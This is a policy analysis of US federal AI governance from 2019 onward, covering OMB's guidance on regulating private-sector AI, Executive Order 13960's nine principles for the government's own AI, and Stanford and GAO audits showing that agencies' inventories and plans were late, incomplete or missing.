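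The most detailed criticism came three weeks after the final version, in Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms*. Brookings approved of regulating AI sector by sector, reserving the strongest protections for the highest risks, and working with standards bodies. But it objected that OMB's guidance was unbalanced, with whole sections on alternatives to regulation and on reducing barriers but no comparable account of how AI could harm people.

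Brookings particularly objected to OMB's remark that many AI applications "do not necessarily raise novel issues," replying that many others do. It argued that AI can make discrimination systematic, shift power from consumers and workers to companies, make surveillance cheap, and leave people less able to understand or challenge a decision. Brookings listed agencies that already needed new rules or tougher enforcement, including the FDA on medical devices, the Transportation Department on self-driving cars, and the Labor Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission on hiring software. In its view, OMB had turned reasonable principles into a checklist that agencies had to complete before acting, and OIRA's small staff might lack the expertise to judge the results.

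The best argument for the guidance is that it used human performance as the baseline for judging AI. Human doctors, drivers and recruiters make mistakes, and a regulator that looks only at an AI system's failures may keep a worse arrangement in place. Existing laws on safety and discrimination also still apply when a company uses AI, so declining to write a new rule doesn't leave a product unregulated. The guidance also left room for new rules, and Wiley, which advises companies on regulation, thought it might even lead to rules on privacy and on explaining AI decisions.

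Brookings has the stronger argument on one point, which is that agencies had to demonstrate the need for a rule but didn't have to explain to the public why they had done nothing. OMB could have corrected this with little effort by asking each agency to list the serious AI harms within its field and say how existing law dealt with them. This would have preserved the comparison with existing systems, which is the part of the guidance most worth keeping.

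### Allies and the European Union

The administration was more willing to sign international principles on AI than to accept binding rules. In May 2019 the United States and 41 other countries adopted the nonbinding OECD AI Principles, which call for AI that is fair, transparent, safe and accountable. A year later the United States joined the Global Partnership on AI, a forum for research and policy that Canada and France had promoted through the G7. The United States was the last G7 country to join because American officials feared that the body would slow AI development.

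Kratsios openly criticized the European Union's approach to regulating AI. When OMB released its draft guidance in January 2020, the White House urged Europe to avoid heavy-handed rules. The following month, the European Commission published a white paper proposing binding requirements for high-risk AI, including checks before a product went on sale. Kratsios objected that the paper divided AI too crudely into high-risk and other uses, when risk is a matter of degree.

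The objection had some force, but the two approaches were closer than he suggested, since OMB also told agencies to match the strictness of regulation to the level of risk. The Commission and OMB disagreed mainly over who should decide and when. The Commission wanted one law with common duties for high-risk products, whereas OMB wanted each regulator to justify its own rules. The final guidance was more conciliatory. Vought told agencies to avoid needless divergence from the "risk-based approaches" of major trading partners and to consider international frameworks the country had already joined, a description that fits the OECD principles.

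### What carried over after January 2025

The guidance still appears to be in force. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, searched the guidance and other documents for current AI requirements, and it noted that the 2019 order remained in effect. OMB's list of memoranda on the White House site, which runs from January 2025 to 24 June 2026, includes rescissions of other memoranda but no title rescinding this one. The guidance now has little practical effect because its only firm deadline passed in 2021.

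The ideas in the 2020 guidance have fared better than the guidance itself. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's main AI order and signed another, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), in which he told OMB to revise two Biden-era memoranda on the government's own AI. According to the law firm Paul Hastings, the AI Action Plan released that July included removing "onerous regulations" among its main aims. Trump also ordered independent regulators to submit their significant rules to OIRA, which gave OMB the power over those agencies that it had lacked in 2020.

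Trump's approach to state AI laws later became much more aggressive. In a December 2025 order, he wrote that AI companies must be free to innovate "without cumbersome regulation" and that excessive state rules stood in the way (Federal Register, 2025). He gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, the National Law Review reported. In 2020, OMB had only suggested that agencies might sometimes use their own powers against such laws. Under the new approach, the government can challenge a state law before a regulator writes a federal rule, but it must persuade judges that the state law is invalid.

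The clearest break with the 2020 guidance concerns the most advanced general-purpose models. In June 2026 Trump signed an order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that encourages developers to give the government access to such models 30 days before release. An earlier outline had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One (2026). McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that federal agencies are to decide which models are covered, based on how capable they are at cyber operations. The scheme is voluntary, and the order forbids agencies to require licenses or approval before release, which is consistent with the 2020 approach.

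The government has nevertheless restricted particular models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. Export controls can take effect without the public comment and cost-benefit analysis that OMB had wanted before any new AI rule.

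## The order on government's own use of AI, and how far agencies complied

The OMB guidance did not cover the government's own use of AI. Trump addressed that sixteen days later in the 2020 order, signed on 3 December. He set nine principles for civilian agencies and told each agency to list its AI applications, check them against the principles and publish the list. Almost all of this work fell to the Biden administration. Researchers at Stanford and auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) later found that agencies had done much of it late, incompletely or not at all.

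### What the order required

The White House's *Executive Order 13960* (2020) contains the nine principles, which apply when an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI.

| Principle | What agencies had to do |
|---|---|
| Lawful | Follow the Constitution and the law, including on privacy and civil rights |
| Purposeful | Look for uses whose benefits "significantly outweigh the risks" |
| Accurate | Use AI for the purposes it was trained for, and make sure it works reliably |
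| Safe | Protect it against weaknesses, manipulation and attack |
| Understandable | Make sure that experts and users can understand what it does well enough |
| Traceable | Assign human responsibilities and document the design, inputs and outputs |
| Monitored | Test it regularly and keep a way to switch it off |
| Transparent | Tell Congress and the public about it where practicable |
| Accountable | Enforce and audit safeguards, and train staff |

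Trump told agencies to look for uses of AI with benefits well above the risks, a stricter standard than OMB had set for companies. OMB had told regulators that they should presumably permit private AI that reduces risk overall. Trump's order required less on discrimination, because it covered fairness only through a general reference to civil rights, while the OMB guidance had made fairness a separate principle.

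Trump exempted the Defense Department and agencies that belong wholly to the intelligence community, which had adopted their own AI principles earlier in 2020. The order's definition of an agency also excluded independent regulators. Covered agencies could ignore AI in national security systems, AI research, and AI built into common commercial products such as word processors. They had to count AI that contractors built for them, and to include both current and planned uses.

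The order then set a series of deadlines, most of which depended on an earlier step. The first step was the responsibility of the Chief Information Officers Council (CIO Council), which brings together the heads of information technology at federal agencies.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date if every step was on time |
|---|---|---|
| Each agency names a responsible official | 30 days | 2 January 2021 |
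| CIO Council issues criteria and a format for inventories | 60 days | 1 February 2021 |
| OMB publishes a roadmap of the AI guidance it plans to write | 180 days | 1 June 2021 |
| Agencies complete their first inventories | 180 days after the criteria | 31 July 2021 |
| Agencies share inventories with one another | 60 days after the inventory | 29 September 2021 |
| Agencies publish inventories, and approve plans to fix or retire AI that breaks the principles | 120 days after the inventory | 28 November 2021 |
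| Agencies try to carry out those plans | 180 days after approval | 27 May 2022 |

When Trump left office on 20 January 2021, only the first of these steps was due, along with two minor tasks that had a 45-day limit. The CIO Council issued its criteria in October 2021, eight months late, and gave agencies until 22 March 2022 to submit their inventories.

### One application, step by step

U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services, part of the Department of Homeland Security, takes applicants' fingerprints for FBI checks. Applicants whose prints are unusable have to come back. The agency listed a model that appears to flag such prints before the applicant leaves. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) quotes the agency's estimates that the model could catch 98 percent of rejected submissions and might have saved 42,763 appointments in 2020, but that staff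 would have to retake prints at 11 percent of visits.

The model falls within the order because it serves the agency's mission and isn't an ordinary commercial product. On the CIO Council's form, the department had to give its name, the office responsible, a contact, a summary of up to 200 words, and its stage of development, and say whether to withhold the entry from the public.

Next the department had to check the model against the principles. The estimates help with the second principle because they compare the appointments saved with the prints retaken. Suppose reviewers found that nobody had tested the model since the agency bought new scanners. That would violate the principle on monitoring, and perhaps the one on accuracy. The department would have 120 days to write a plan to retest or retire the model and get its responsible official's approval. It would then have 180 days to "strive"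 to carry out the plan with its existing resources. Meanwhile it would publish the entry and share it with other agencies, some of which also take fingerprints.

The department published the entry but did not prepare a plan for bringing its AI into line with the order, and GAO found in September 2023 that it still had none. No one outside an agency had to approve its judgment of its own applications, and the order gave the public no right to sue over it.

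### What the Stanford researchers could verify

Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho studied the two executive orders together with the AI in Government Act, which Congress passed in December 2020. The Act required OMB to guide agencies on buying and using AI, and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) to create a job category for AI work. It also required the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, to run a center that helps agencies adopt AI.

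The researchers split the three documents into 45 requirements and looked for public evidence on each in October and November 2022. They gave agencies credit for work finished late. When they found nothing and the agency had no duty to report publicly, they usually marked the requirement as unknown rather than unmet.

| Document | Requirements | Implemented | Not implemented | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
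| 2019 order | 23 | 9 | 1 | 13 |
| 2020 order | 16 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| AI in Government Act | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 45 | 12 | 7 | 26 |

The abstract gives the verified share as "fewer than 40 percent," which is true but makes it sound higher than the actual 27 percent (12 of 45). The main text gives 11 instead of 12, apparently by mistake. The 26 unknowns show that the public could not tell whether agencies had complied, which is a real failing in orders meant to build public trust, but they don't show that agencies did nothing.

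The search could also miss work that agencies had done but not made public. For example, the researchers recorded that OPM had failed to send Congress a plan for the new job category. GAO, which could ask agencies for unpublished documents, found that OPM had sent the plan in December 2021, about seven months late.

Some of the successes predated the requirements they met. The researchers marked two requirements of the 2020 order as implemented: the CIO Council's criteria and an AI track in a fellowship program for outside technologists. But officials told GAO that the AI track dated from March 2020, nine months before Trump ordered it. That leaves the criteria as the only new result of the order that the researchers could confirm. The General Services Administration had also opened its AI center in 2019, before the Act required one.

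They then searched for use case inventories at 220 agencies and sub-agencies. Many of these may not use AI, and neither Trump nor the CIO Council had said whether agencies without AI should file an empty list. The researchers therefore also calculated results for narrower groups, including agencies that an earlier study had found were using or considering AI in 2019.

| Group | Without a public inventory, counting sub-agencies separately | Without a public inventory, counting parent agencies only |
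|---|---|---|
| All agencies | 168 of 220 (76%) | 61 of 78 (78%) |
| More than 400 employees | 78 of 125 (62%) | 21 of 37 (57%) |
| Known to use or consider AI | 23 of 49 (47%) | 11 of 23 (48%) |

The last row is the fairest measure of compliance, and nearly half of the agencies in it did not comply. The biggest departments complied more often. Of the 22 agencies covered by both the order and a 1990 law on financial management, 17 had published an inventory or declared they had no AI to list.

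Even published inventories could be incomplete. Customs and Border Protection left out the facial recognition system it uses to check travelers entering and leaving the country, although it had published six privacy assessments of the system and a website about it. The Energy Department listed 45 uses from three offices, although another of its offices had boasted in 2020 of more than 60 AI projects. By contrast, the government's weather and ocean agency, which had less to fear from disclosure, supplied 36 of the Commerce Department's 49 entries.

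### What the auditors found

GAO published its own audit of 23 large civilian agencies in December 2023, using both the inventories they had submitted to OMB and the public versions. Twenty agencies reported 1,241 uses of AI for fiscal year 2022, and the other three reported none. NASA and the Commerce Department accounted for more than half of these. About half of the uses were scientific, such as counting seabirds in drone photographs.

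Only 228 of the uses were in operation. Another 516 were planned, and agencies left the stage blank for most of the rest. Agencies withheld 353 uses from the public or did not mark them for release. Nine agencies wrongly included a total of 277 research projects, and the State Department later removed 15 entries because they were not AI.

Five agencies had filled in every required field for every use they listed: the Education and Justice departments, the National Science Foundation (NSF), OPM and the Social Security Administration. Together they had listed just 19 uses. An agency could also fill in every field and still leave out some uses. Lawrence and colleagues had noticed that Social Security's list omitted an antifraud system on which the agency had published a privacy assessment.

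All 23 agencies had named a responsible official. Fewer had plans to fix or retire AI that broke the principles. Ten had a plan, two had part of one and eight had none. The Commerce and Interior departments said their AI already complied, which may be true, but an agency that hadn't checked carefully could say the same. The auditors made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, and most of the agencies agreed with theirs.

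### Agency plans and the missing list

Compliance was worst on the agency plans, in which regulators were to describe their powers over AI in the private sector. The plans were due in May 2021, but by November 2022 Lawrence and colleagues could find only five from the 41 agencies that were probably required to publish one.

Their total of 41 was an estimate, because the co-chairs of the Select Committee on AI had never published a list of the agencies that the 2019 order covered. The researchers asked a committee member for the list and got no answer. OSTP later told GAO that it had designated 14 of the 23 agencies in the audit as covered by the order. Three of the five published plans came from those 14 agencies, so 79 percent of the agencies on OSTP's list had not published one. The other two plans came from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Agency for International Development,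 which were not on the list.

OSTP had never sent agencies the list of those covered. One agency told GAO that it was "likely" covered, another that it "appears to be," and two did not know. OSTP correctly replied that the order did not require it to notify anyone. It also said that the covered agencies were the members of the Select Committee, who knew that they were members. But the order let the committee's co-chairs decide which agencies were covered, so an agency could not tell from membership alone. GAO stood by its recommendation that OSTP send out a list.

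The published plans varied widely. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) identified 11 statutes that let it regulate AI, 32 collections of information and four planned regulatory actions. The Energy Department wrote "None" in every section. EPA, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Agency for International Development listed no statutes.

By 2023 the Justice Department had a plan too. But 16 of the 23 agencies in the audit reported that they had no regulatory powers over AI, an answer that OMB's narrowly worded template made easy to give. The Labor Department was one of the 16, although Brookings had listed it in 2020 among the agencies that needed to do more about AI.

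### Why agencies fell short

Lawrence and colleagues mainly blame too few staff, too little expertise and weak leadership, and say ambiguous instructions made these problems worse. They leave open the possibility that agencies did not take orders issued at the end of a presidency seriously.

The requirements were ambiguous enough that agencies did not know whether the 2019 order covered them. The Agriculture Department explained its missing agency plan by saying that its AI work was mostly internal research, although the plan was supposed to cover private AI. Veterans Affairs entered "FDA approved" as a stage of development because none of the choices on the form fitted. The Stanford researchers pointed out that the exemption for common commercial products might now cover ChatGPT, even where an agency relies on it for something important. But ambiguity can't explain why OMB missed its deadline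 for the roadmap, since the order requiring it named OMB, the task and the date.

The evidence on staffing is weaker. Interior blamed its missing agency plan on a lack of resources, and OPM blamed delays to the job category on competing demands from Congress. Trump had also given agencies no money for the work. The inventory figures are consistent with a lack of resources: 90 of the 95 smallest agencies had no inventory, compared with 62 percent of the larger ones. But small agencies are also less likely to use AI, and the researchers did not test whether agencies with more technical staff complied better.

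The change of administration probably caused some of the delay, since it came just as the CIO Council was due to write its criteria. It does not explain the rest well. Trump was still president when OMB issued its guidance on private AI, fifteen months late. The AI in Government Act applied regardless of who was president, yet the researchers could verify only one of its six requirements. Biden also left the 2020 order in place, and agencies filed their first inventories under him.

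Weak supervision contributed more to agencies' failure to comply than is usually recognized. After the Stanford team released its first findings in December 2022, several agencies, including the Education and Treasury departments, posted inventories or statements that they had nothing to list. All but one of the agencies known to have done so were covered by the 1990 law, which gives OMB more authority over their financial management. These agencies probably acted because someone had noticed that their lists were missing and OMB was in a position to ask for them, not because they had gained many new experts within a few months.

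### The inventories since 2023

Congress had by then required the inventories by law, through the Advancing American AI Act, part of the defense authorization act for 2023. Agencies carried out other parts of the 2020 order more slowly. OPM published its list of job-rotation programs in February 2024, three years late. GAO reported that most of the 35 recommendations, including the one to OSTP, were still open by the summer of 2024. It accepted Biden's AI order of October 2023, which Trump later revoked, as the roadmap that had been due from OMB in June 2021.

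In September 2025, GAO counted 94 government-wide requirements on AI and ten oversight groups with a role in federal AI. It did not test compliance again, so the 2023 audit is still the best evidence on how well agencies follow the rules.

Agencies now report far more uses of AI. At 11 agencies GAO examined, the number of listed uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. The 2025 inventory contains 3,611 uses, more than double the previous year's 1,757, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). That article counted 56 agencies that submitted inventories, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* counted 41 that took part, up from 21 in 2023. The two counts may differ because some agencies submitted empty inventories.

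Part of the growth comes from better reporting. The Justice Department listed four uses for 2022, in one of the five inventories that the auditors found complete. Brookings found 170 uses related to law enforcement in the department's later inventory, 54 percent of the total, which implies about 315 uses. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that the government-wide increase probably reflected both new AI and fuller reporting, as well as especially fast growth in NASA's list. Most of the uses were still in pilots or earlier stages. Agencies varied widely in how many they classed as "high-impact," the category that must meet minimum risk-management standards.

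The 2020 order remains one of the legal bases for the inventories. EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* page, which includes a file updated in May 2026, cites both the order and the Advancing American AI Act. The page does not establish how far OMB's current memoranda rely on the order, but this matters less than it once did. If a president revoked the order, the Act would still require agencies to give Congress an inventory, though they might no longer have to test each application against Trump's nine principles.
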